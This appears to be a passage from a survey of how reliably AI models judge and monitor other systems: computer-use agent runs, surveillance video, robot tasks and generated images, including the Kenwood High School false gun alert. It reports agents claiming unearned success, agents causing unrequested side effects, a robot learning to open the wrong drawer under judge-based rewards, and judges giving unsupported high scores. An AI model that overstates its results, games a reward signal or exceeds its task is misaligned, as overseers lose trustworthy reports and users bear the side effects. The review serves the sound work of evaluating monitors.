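To find out which evidence the judges' verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time. Changing the screenshots had very little effect. Accuracy changed by less than half a point when judges saw the last three screenshots instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two. When the researchers varied the number of final screenshots from one to 16, each judge's accuracy changed by two or three points, in no consistent direction.

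Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, and 22.7% of the verdicts flipped. The loss was several times larger on websites, where an important search term the agent typed early on may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots.

The two averages imply that about 15% of the verdicts went from right to wrong without the text and about 8% went from wrong to right, since every flip does one or the other. Some flips in each direction are noise, because rerunning a judge on identical input also flips 6 to 9% of its verdicts. The text evidently helps judges more often than it misleads them.

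Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, and that this is why they accept failed runs. The first claim has good support, but the experiment does not test the second directly. When the researchers removed only the agent's thoughts, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. If the thoughts had mostly misled the judges, accuracy should have risen. The action log, which the researchers kept, may still contain the agent's declaration that the task is done. A better test would delete only the claims of success and count the false acceptances.

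These experiments always left the judge at least one screenshot, so they also don't show that judges can work without any. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) removed all the screenshots. A judge that had only the instruction and the log of actions reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, where guessing would score 50%, and accepted two thirds of the faulty runs.

The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from who performed the runs. People recorded the AgentHorizon runs, so the logs list clicks and typing but contain no reasoning or closing report. Judges have to work out from the screenshots what the person was doing, whereas in OSReward they can read the agent's explanation.

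In BrowserArena, Anupam and colleagues showed GPT-4o two agents' attempts at the same task and asked which was better, or whether they tied. GPT-4o agreed with the original user 79% of the time when it had only the text, 68% when it had both the text and the screen recordings, and 48% when it had only the recordings. Adding the recordings to the text therefore seems to have made GPT-4o a worse judge.

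This finding comes from only 25 tasks, so the gap between 68% and 79% is about three tasks. People also found the comparisons difficult. When a new group judged the same pairs, their majority choice matched the original user's on 63% of the tasks, and the mismatches were mainly due to disagreement about when to call a tie. GPT-4o is also an old model. The experiment is a reason to test a monitor with and without recordings, but it is too small to justify leaving recordings out.

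### Rerunning, voting and extra training

Small changes to the screenshots barely affected average accuracy but flipped 5 to 7% of individual verdicts. Flips in opposite directions largely cancel out when a company estimates what share of its agents' runs succeed, but a single flip can change the outcome for a customer whose refund depends on that verdict.

Having several judges vote helps little. A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost. The judges tend to be wrong about the same runs, so an added judge mostly repeats the others' mistakes. Choosing models from different companies barely changes this. The average agreement between two judges (kappa) was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

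Sun and colleagues also report that at least one of the pooled judges was right on 99% of the runs. They take this as a sign that the pool only lacks a way to pick out the correct verdict. But a pool can score this high without any accurate judges. With only two possible answers, a pool of one judge that always says "success" and another that always says "fail" would contain the correct verdict every time.

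Having judges reason more before giving a verdict brought small gains, from 2.8 points for the weakest judge tested to 0.4 for the strongest. Using a stronger judge helps more, but it becomes expensive when an operator needs many verdicts. One modest training run for an agent can require 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers therefore trained a small open judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, which would cost about $68 for the same number of verdicts. They trained it first on runs where several strong judges agreed, then in a shorter round on mostly false successes. Accuracy on the full set rose from 76.7% to 86.1%.

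That gain looks more modest under signal detection theory. Calculated from the published recall figures, the criterion c fell from about +1.0 to almost zero, while d′ went from about 2.5 to 2.2. The earlier d′ rests on only about five rejected successes, so the apparent fall means little. The training seems to have removed the model's leniency without making it better at telling good runs from bad ones. This suggests that an operator with a lenient judge may gain a lot from moving the judge's threshold.

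### Why some studies find near-human agreement

WindowsWorld gives a much more favourable impression of model judges. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-Plus's judgements with the consensus of two people on 100 tasks. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for 518 intermediate checkpoints and 0.83 for the final verdicts.

OSReward's percentages convert to a kappa of about 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set and about 0.35 on the hard runs. Qwen3-VL-235B, from the same model family as the WindowsWorld judge, reaches only about 0.50 on the full set. Judge quality therefore can't explain most of the gap, which probably comes from several differences between the tests.

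A checkpoint is easier to judge than a whole task. For example, one WindowsWorld checkpoint requires the file "logo_raw.png" to be open, which a single screenshot can show. Li and colleagues also had people remove tasks with ambiguous instructions or subjective criteria. OSReward, by contrast, deliberately kept open-ended tasks that no simple program could check, and its judges had to decide whether the agent had met every part of the instruction.

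The unit can't be the whole explanation, since kappa was also high for WindowsWorld's final verdicts. WindowsWorld's failures were probably easier to recognise. The best agent completed only about 20% of the tasks, and many runs went wrong very early. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, 39% of the runs on feasible tasks involving several applications missed the first checkpoint. A run that never opens the right file doesn't look much like a success, whereas the failures in OSReward's hard portion look like finished work.

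Judges can also be less accurate on longer runs. WindowsWorld stopped its agents after 15 to 40 steps, depending on task difficulty. Sun and colleagues also tested their judges on OSWorld, an older desktop benchmark in which a program checks each result. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the rate of false acceptances rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to the judges' input, since the last five screenshots can't confirm everything a long task required. But long runs are also more likely to fail, so a lenient judge would be less accurate on them anyway.

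The final difference is how well people agree among themselves, which also limited the Universal Verifier's kappa.

Most of the remaining errors in WindowsWorld came from limits on what was visible in the screenshots. The judge wrongly accepted tasks as successful when the history suggested that an action had worked but another window covered the result. It missed real successes when the right state appeared only briefly before the agent minimised or switched the window. An extra screenshot at the right moment could prevent both kinds of error.

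### Judging a run step by step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took the idea of smaller units further by dividing 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. People labeled every step of the agents' runs. The judge received a whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and had to produce the same labels.

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, with a human reviewer who labelled the runs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight and is 100 for perfect agreement.

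| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

By the end of a run, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, against 95.6% for the reviewer. This is the newest judge in any of these studies, and for narrow questions about completion it is close to a person. (There is no comparison with Claude or Gemini, because their interfaces rejected such large requests.)

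The model did much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu lacked the required option. People answered "not feasible" in 15.3% of cases and the model in 5.1%. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model answered "not feasible" in 9.7% of cases with reasoning switched off. The model is therefore still too optimistic, because although it rarely mistakes an incomplete subgoal for a complete one, it often treats an impossible one as achievable. Its completion scores don't show that it can be relied on to stop hopeless runs early.

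Reasoning raised the step-level score for completion from 67.8 without reasoning to 94.3 at the highest setting, a far larger gain than on OSReward. The OSWorld-Pro judge has to keep track of many subgoals over a long run, which may be why reasoning helps more there.

### Runs that complete the wrong task

A run can finish without obvious errors and still not do what the user asked. AgentHorizon tests this using pairs of similar instructions that differ in one important requirement. Lù and colleagues had people write the instructions and record themselves carrying out each one, then swapped the recordings within each pair so that neither matched its instruction. In one example, the instruction is to design a logo with a triangular accent, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the finished design over 115 steps.

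The benchmark has 523 matched runs and 850 swapped ones, with a median length of 121 steps. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called about 99% of both kinds successful, so the pairing works as intended, and a judge can't do well just by recognising finished work.

Lù and colleagues set aside 528 harder items that three open models had often got wrong. GPT-5.5 achieved the best balanced accuracy on these items, 80.9%, when it worked as an agent that could open screenshots as it chose. It scored 68.6% when it received the whole run at once as small images. Qwen 3.6 27B did better with everything at once (77.6%) than with tools (70.4%).

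| | GPT-5.5, with tools | Qwen 3.6 27B, whole run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Matched runs accepted | 71.8% | 93.8% |
| Swapped runs rejected | 90.0% | 61.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.9% | 77.6% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The last two rows, calculated from the first two, show that these judges distinguish good runs from faulty ones almost equally well, but they tend to make opposite errors. GPT-5.5 rejects more than a quarter of the good runs, and Qwen accepts more than a third of the faulty ones. An operator who filters training examples might prefer GPT-5.5, because plenty of good examples will remain. One who must send every rejected run to a human reviewer might prefer Qwen, if the faulty runs it accepts do little damage.

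On the easier items, the same two set-ups scored 92.6% and 96.0%. These figures are mainly evidence of how well a judge notices one wrong detail in a long, otherwise competent run. They don't predict the error rate on ordinary agent failures, because the recordings contain no crashes, endless loops or abandoned tasks.

In the paired runs, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) gave five older models the same limited evidence on three existing benchmarks and got much better results. GPT-4o was right on 91% of macOS tasks, 77% of OSWorld tasks and 71% of Windows tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89%, 79% and 75%, and the three open models did somewhat worse.

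The difference is probably mostly because ordinary failures often leave a visible trace at the end, such as an unchanged setting, while AgentHorizon's swapped recordings usually don't. Sumyk and Kosovan also used the benchmarks' automatic checks as the correct answers, and such checks can depend on states that no screenshot shows. The two researchers report accuracy without separating failures from successes, so we can't tell from their figures whether the judges were lenient.

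CUAAudit also measured the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and GPT-4o scored 0.091 on the Windows tasks, which is surprisingly good for a judge that was wrong 29% of the time. If it predicts success above a probability of 50% and failure below it, the squared gap for each wrong verdict is at least 0.25, so a 29% error rate gives a score of at least 0.0725. To score 0.091, GPT-4o must then have stated probabilities close to 50% on most of its errors and been nearly certain on most of its correct verdicts. Operators should check for this pattern on their own data before relying on it.

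### Reading the screen itself

On OSReward's hard runs, judges had the most trouble catching failures where the agent misread the screen, followed by those where it clicked or typed the wrong thing. Planning errors were easier to catch because they show up in the agent's text. In one failure, the agent reached the right Yahoo Finance page but misread a figure for Nvidia's shares. To catch that error, a judge has to read the small text on the screen correctly itself.

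Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested screen reading directly in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*. Their benchmark, GUI-HalluBench, has 2,000 cases from English and Chinese interfaces, in which a model is asked for the coordinates of a named element. In about 40% of the cases, the element is near something easily confused with it, such as a "Tennis" icon on a screen that also has "Table Tennis". In the other 60%, the element doesn't exist, and the model should say so.

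On the English screens, GPT-4o located the right element in 47.2% of the confusing cases and correctly refused in 69.4% of the cases with a missing element. Gemini 2.0 did slightly better, at 50.7% and 71.6%. When the element was missing, both models gave coordinates anyway about three times in ten. A monitor with that weakness could confirm a "Payment complete" banner on a page that has none.

The refusal figures may make the models' perception look worse than it is. The prompt told the models to output only coordinates, so a model could refuse only by breaking the format. Some of the invented answers may come from following the format, as with the missing charts in OpenAI's tests. The location task is also harder than a judge's usual work, because a model can recognise that a button is present without being able to locate it exactly. Zhang and colleagues found that models that were poor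 at listing the elements on a screen made both kinds of error more often, and that having a model list the elements before locating one reduced the errors.

### Unsafe actions and unfinished tasks

A judge can be right that a task succeeded and still overlook harm. OSReward defines success as the agent doing what the user asked, so a run could count as a success even if the agent also deleted emails that the user only wanted it to read.

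Sun and colleagues therefore asked judges to rate separately whether the agent in each successful run had done anything outside the task. The judges gave almost every run the top rating. GPT-5.5 did best of the judges reported, with an average recall of 58.7% across the two rating levels. Giving every run the same rating would score 50%. These results are little evidence of how well judges detect serious harm, because only 59 of the 439 rated runs had side effects, all of them minor or reversed by the end of the run. The researchers had removed the only run with lasting damage.

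AgentHorizon is the more useful test because it treats harmful side effects as failures. In one case, the user asked for a project update in the workplace apps Trello and Slack. The recording shows someone posting it to an all-staff channel, which the user had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

When a judge rejected a run, it also had to label the problem as a critical mistake, a misunderstanding or a bad side effect. GPT-5.5 both rejected and correctly labelled 24.1% of the runs with bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of those with critical mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 12.1% of the runs with bad side effects and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 7.3%.

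These figures seem to understate how well the judges notice that something is wrong. On the harder items, GPT-5.5 failed to reject only about 30 of the 301 faulty runs. Even if all 30 had harmful side effects, it still rejected at least about 77 of the 107 runs with such effects. Its main weakness is probably naming the problem. The evidence is less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.7, which failed to reject about 74 of the 301.

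The label still matters because it determines what the operator does next. A misunderstanding usually needs a small correction to the work, while a side effect may require someone to retract a message or withdraw access to a shared file. If a monitor reports the Slack case as a misunderstanding, the operator may correct the project board and never learn that the whole company received the update. An operator who cares about side effects should have the monitor check for them separately from task completion, and should measure how often that check misses them. Lù and colleagues also warn that their benchmark doesn't test whether a judge would recognise a request that is dangerous in itself.

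## How accurately models watch cameras and robots

When a judge wrongly accepts an agent's run, a program can sometimes expose the mistake by checking whether a file exists or a setting has changed. A program can't check a report about camera footage this way. If a model reports a fight in a car park, the only evidence is the video, which may be dark or blurred, or show the people half hidden behind a van.

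A camera records many thousands of frames an hour, and a monitor can examine only a sample of them, so it can miss a punch that falls between two sampled frames. A raised arm in a single frame could be part of a greeting or an attack. The events that matter are rare, which lowers a monitor's precision.

### Warnings before an accident

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could warn of an accident before it happened, using 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 ordinary ones. The videos show driving, home life, healthcare and industry, and the healthcare and industry videos are AI-generated. Annotators marked when the danger first becomes visible and when the accident begins. In one video, an infant starts climbing a crib rail about eight seconds before falling. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a collision with a cyclist.

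Each model received a three-second window of video that moved forward 0.3 seconds at a time, along with a summary of the earlier video. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the danger was visible and at least one second before the accident.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a warning at least a second ahead in 93.6% of the accident videos, but in most of them its first warning came before there was anything to warn about. Its first warning was well timed in 30.8% of the videos, and it was both well timed and about the right hazard in only 20.0%, the best result of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.3% on the same measure and raised at least one false alarm on 46.7% of the ordinary videos.

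Claude did much better on home and surveillance footage than on driving footage. Its first warning was well timed 56.2% of the time in home and surveillance footage, but only 6.2% of the time in driving footage. It raised false alarms on 22.7% of ordinary home and surveillance videos and 81.9% of ordinary driving videos, with an average of 38.9 false warnings per ordinary driving video. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home, such as open flames, tend to look unusual, whereas traffic just before a crash looks much like other traffic.

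The paper concludes that the models behave like an alarm with a single sensitivity knob, because the models that caught more dangers also raised more false alarms (the correlation was 0.64). This seems too strong, since that correlation leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained. Monitors that could partly tell dangerous scenes from safe ones would also show this pattern if they had different thresholds for raising an alarm. The false alarm measure is also strict by design, because a model has more than three chances per second to raise a false alarm and a single one counts against the whole video.

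Speed is a more immediate obstacle. The test paused the video while each model answered, which isn't possible with a real camera. Of the first warnings that came between the first sign of danger and the accident, half came 1.7 seconds or less before the accident. The fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds per call, so most of these warnings would have arrived too late. Zhao and colleagues estimate that watching one camera with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day at one call every three seconds. The pace used in the test would cost ten times as much.

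### Searching footage for a named event

Reviewing recorded footage is less demanding, because nobody is waiting for an alarm. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps police find the relevant part of a recording. It takes one frame per second and asks a VLM about a specific crime, for example "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" They ran four older models of about 7 billion parameters on 950 videos from UCF-Crime, a standard collection of real surveillance footage, and hand-labelled 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

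| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 6.4% | 0.9 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.7% | 17.8% | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78.3% | 55.0% | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 94.7% | 82.0% | 0.7 | −1.3 |

All four models have a similarly low d′, so they differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. Cavasin and colleagues prefer Qwen2.5-VL because it raises few false alarms, which is reasonable if officers have little time.

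Missing a frame is less serious than missing an event, since most crimes last for many frames. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos. In the other third, an officer would find nothing, and some of the flagged frames were presumably the wrong ones. The claim that the system saves 85% of review time is based on comparing the computer's processing time with the length of the video, and leaves out the time an officer spends looking at the flagged frames.

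The false alarm rates in the table are probably too high for an ordinary camera, because the "other frames" come from the crime videos and may show the same people a minute before the robbery. On 50 normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only 0.07% of frames. However, asking more questions can produce more false alarms. On average, a single question about a crime set off a false alarm on 1.5% of the normal videos. If an operator asked about all 13 kinds of event in the dataset, anywhere from 1.5% to 20% of normal videos could have at least one false alarm, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

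The alternative is to ask about unusual behaviour in general. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* by cutting two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each clip contained anomalous behaviour. They tried 13 wordings, each with and without a list of the events to look for.

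| Best result with a list | Recall without the list | Recall with it | Precision without the list | Precision with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 3-second clips | 4.5% | 53.3% | 100% | 81.2% |
| CHAD, 2-second clips | 2.1% | 33.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |

Without the list, the model missed nearly all the abnormal clips. With it, the model found about half of those in ShanghaiTech and a third of those in CHAD. On ShanghaiTech, false alarms rose from none to about 12 for every 100 abnormal clips. On CHAD, one wording did slightly worse with the list when the clips were three seconds long.

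Yao and colleagues think the model can detect the events but is not confident enough to report them. It may also lack information about what counts as abnormal at the site. As they point out, running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area, and a list of events conveys some of those local rules. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) similarly argues that the word "anomaly" gives a model little to look for, while a named action gives it more.

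These gains are probably larger than an operator would get, because the datasets' creators wrote the lists, which therefore included the kinds of event in the test. An operator's list would omit unforeseen events, and for those the recall without the list is the better guide.

Privacy filters can also make a monitor less reliable. Many sites have to protect the privacy of people on camera, so Benschop and colleagues repeated their fight test with faces blurred. The false alarm rate rose from 20.5% to 31% for Gemma 3 and by 9 points for Qwen2.5-VL. When they replaced whole bodies with computer-generated ones, VideoLLaMA 3's false alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 2%, but its accuracy also fell by 8.8 points, so it must have caught only about half of the fights, compared with three quarters before. An operator who plans to use a privacy filter should test the monitor with the filter on.

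### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, the camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a possible gun when 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a crisp packet. He was one of four Black teenagers waiting outside the school for a lift home after football practice. The system, made by Omnilert, is a dedicated gun detector, so the case doesn't measure how accurate VLMs are, but it shows that an alarm can cause harm even after people have recognised it as false.

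Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the alert. Omnilert issued it at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

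*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' legal complaint about the police response. According to the complaint, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapons.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that the detector had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object sticking out slightly past the fingers, and not to the crisp packet alone, The Baltimore Banner reported. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and ignores race. Allen's grandfather disputes this, and a detector that ignores race could still make more errors with some groups than with others.

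The report also explains how a cancelled alert could still reach the police. The principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and zoomed in on the image, which could hide the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people received the alert, although the district's procedure left the decision to its safety office and copied other staff only for awareness. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app and hold training twice a year.

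On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. On the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students' lawyers say that the principal forwarded a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The complaint also alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error before passing the alert on. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, reports that it further alleges officials had no protocols to protect against false alerts. The students want damages and a court order barring such systems in the county until it has adequate procedures. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed.

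A more accurate detector would have prevented this incident. So would a cancellation that replaced the original alert on every phone, or a dispatcher who checked the alert's status before sending officers. A VLM that raises alarms would need the same safeguards.

### Dedicated detectors and general models

A dedicated detector can recognize only what its makers trained it to recognize. Omnilert's software detects guns, so it can't check whether a student has collapsed or identify what else an object in someone's hand might be. An operator can ask a VLM either question and add new ones by typing them.

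A dedicated detector can raise false alarms on harmless things that resemble its target, and can miss targets that the camera doesn't show clearly. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes a second lawsuit, which alleges that Omnilert's system missed the handgun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The suit also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has ruled on those claims. A VLM shares these weaknesses, and its error rates also depend on the prompt. In the study by Borodin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 87% of abnormal videos with a two-sentence instruction and 30% with a prompt that included worked examples.

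The same study also compared VLMs with PEL4VAD, a detector trained specifically to score surveillance video for anomalies. The rates below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall on UCF-Crime.

| | Abnormal videos missed | Normal videos flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEL4VAD | 10.7% | 14.7% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 13.3% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| InternVL3-2B, with extra training | 14.3% | 1.8% | 3.2 |

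By these figures, a small VLM can match or beat a dedicated detector, but the comparison may not be fair. The test set has 290 videos, and PEL4VAD's percentages fit that total. InternVL3-2B's percentages only work out if the researchers scored it on 252 videos, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's imply about 198. If the missing videos were harder than average, the VLMs' scores are too high. The study also doesn't establish which kind of system is faster, because the timings it lists for PEL4VAD are identical to the last digit to those of a VLM in another table.

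Qwen2.5-VL-7B's d′ of 2.6 here is also far above the 0.9 it reached in VESSI on footage from the same collection. In VESSI it had to judge single frames, and many of the harmless ones came from minutes before or after a crime. In this test it saw frames from across the whole video and had to tell crime videos from entirely normal ones. A supplier could truthfully quote either result, so a buyer needs to ask which task the figure describes.

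Some systems combine the two by having a detector watch continuously and a VLM review only its alerts. This avoids the cost of sending every moment of video to a large model, and the VLM can consider context that the detector ignores. The figures from Baltimore County show how much reviewing there is to do. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. Together, that is fewer than four calls for every 10,000 flagged objects. (The students' complaint treats all the other alerts as false positives, but some involved replica weapons or objects worth checking.)

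Borodin and colleagues tested their models separately, so their results allow only an estimate of how well such a review would work. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B reviewed PEL4VAD's alerts and the two made unrelated errors, false alarms would fall from 14.7% of normal videos to about 1%. Detections would also fall, from 89% of abnormal videos to 77%, because the reviewer would reject some real alerts and couldn't recover events the detector missed. Their errors are probably related, since poor light or an awkward angle affects both models, so false alarms would probably fall by less. The prompt could reduce the benefit further, because a VLM given "the detector found a gun" may accept that claim, as models did with false counts.

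### Judging whether a robot finished its task

A model that judges a robot's work looks at camera images and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and decides whether the robot did it. Its mistakes can be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

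Raising the threshold for a success can reduce false acceptances. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small Qwen model accepted too many failed runs when asked for a plain yes or no. False acceptances dropped substantially when a run counted as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. The higher threshold also rejects more successful runs, and the model had already rejected 7 of 22 under the plain question.

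These verdicts matter more when they serve as training rewards, because the robot then learns to do whatever the judge scores highly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer, using scores from two such judges, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's record of whether the drawer had opened, a kind of ground truth that a real camera can't supply.

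| Source of the reward | Right drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on either judge's scores made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. An engineer tracking only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. On a real robot arm, training on Robometer's scores also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

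Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Luo and colleagues found that it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%. The overall figure hid this weakness because the robot achieved very little in most failed attempts, which made them easy to recognise. OSReward's judges had a similar weakness with failed runs that looked like finished work.

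The explanation lies in how this type of training changes behaviour. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its score:

p<sub>new</sub>(x) = p<sub>old</sub>(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is an attempt, r(x) is its score, β controls how closely the robot sticks to its original behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve nothing. If a judge scores the first two groups at 0.8 and the last at 0.2, and β is 0.6 (the scores and β are invented), the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common, even though it scores no higher than opening the right one, because both score much higher than achieving nothing.

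An engineer can therefore look for the problem before training. Luo and colleagues did so for a second task, in which the robot had to stack one cube and leave a decoy alone. They used the scores of the untrained robot's attempts to predict which of three arrangements of the cubes would go wrong. Training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

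They also found a repair, which was to redraw each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, then score the new images. The robot then gained nothing by moving the wrong drawer. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. Redrawing a scene is much harder with real footage than in a simulator, where it is easy. Where it isn't possible, an engineer can still sort the untrained robot's failures by type and check whether any type scores well above the attempts it could replace.

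## How accurately models judge images, web pages and charts

Judging a generated image, a web page or a chart is in some ways simpler than watching a robot, because the object holds still, all of it is usually in view, and there is a written request to compare it with. Companies use models as judges to pick the best of several outputs and to rank and train image generators. The judges' accuracy depends at least as much on the form of answer they are asked to give as on the choice of model.

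### Scores, choices and checklists

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "three red cups left of a lamp". A judge can give the result a single score, choose the better of two results, or answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the request. The table shows what single scores and checklist answers might look like for four images. The scores are invented, and the checklist answers are all correct.

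| Image | Score out of 10 | Three cups? | All red? | All left of the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Four red cups, left of the lamp | 8 | no | yes | yes |
| Three red cups, right of the lamp | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| As requested, but a handle melts into the table | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

The single score reflects the melted handle, which the checklist misses because it only detects faults that its questions cover. But the score doesn't distinguish a wrong count from a wrong position, and a program that accepts any score of 8 or more would accept both images. The checklist detects both errors and identifies which one occurred, so the user knows what to fix.

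Asking a judge to choose between two images is useful when the differences are hard to rate on a scale, but the choice doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. The judge would probably still pick a winner between the image with four cups and the one with the cups on the wrong side.

### High scores without stated support

*SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested how VLMs score images, using 173,810 portraits of fantasy characters. An image generator drew each character from a description of 150 to 250 words taken from a creative writing site. Six VLMs then gave each portrait a single score from 0 to 100 for how well it matched its description, with reasons in under 40 words.

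Software extracted the visual features from each description, such as "long silver hair", and looked for them in the model's reasons. R⁺ is the share of features that the reasons mention as present, and R⁻ is the share that they mention as missing, with distinctive features counting for more. The gap between score and stated evidence, which the paper calls the Bluffing Coefficient, is:

B = score/100 − R⁺ + R⁻

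A model that gives a score of 90 while mentioning 20% of the features as present and none as missing gets a B of 0.7. Shah and colleagues call a verdict sycophantic if the score is at least 70 and R⁺ is below 0.30, unless the reasons just copy the description. They also counted justified low scores, which are scores of 40 or less with reasons that name enough missing features.

| Model | Parameters | Mean score | High scores without support | Justified low scores |
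|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-VL | 450 million | 88.8 | 22.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 86.0 | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.2 billion | 61.9 | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 82.8 | 10.5% | 0.01% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | 73.7 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 8 billion | 56.0 | 8.5% | 22.6% |

The paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between the rate of unsupported high scores and the logarithm of model size. That result depends heavily on the smallest model, LFM2-VL. Without it, the correlation is about −0.71, which could easily be chance with only five models left. All six are small open models, so the study doesn't show how often large commercial models give unsupported high scores.

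The software compares the model's reasons with the description and never checks the portrait, so these rates also don't measure false acceptance. A judge that copies "golden skin" from the description gets credit whether or not the portrait shows it. A correct score of 85 may also be counted as sycophantic because the judge's explanation was limited to 40 words.

In one case, the description was of a ten-foot shadow creature with several mouths, but the portrait showed a person in dark clothes and sunglasses. Qwen2-VL gave the portrait 100 and LFM2-VL gave it 95, while LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision gave it 0. Qwen2-VL's scores hardly varied across the set (a standard deviation of 5.8 points), so they can't have carried much information about the portraits.

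Some newer models give unstable scores. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five judges rate edited images from 1 to 10 on three qualities. When the researchers repeated the same request, Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings moved by 1.3 to 1.5 points on average and GPT-5.5's by about one point. With that much noise, a single rating from either model can't separate an 8 from a 7. Kimi K2.5's ratings moved by only about 0.2 points.

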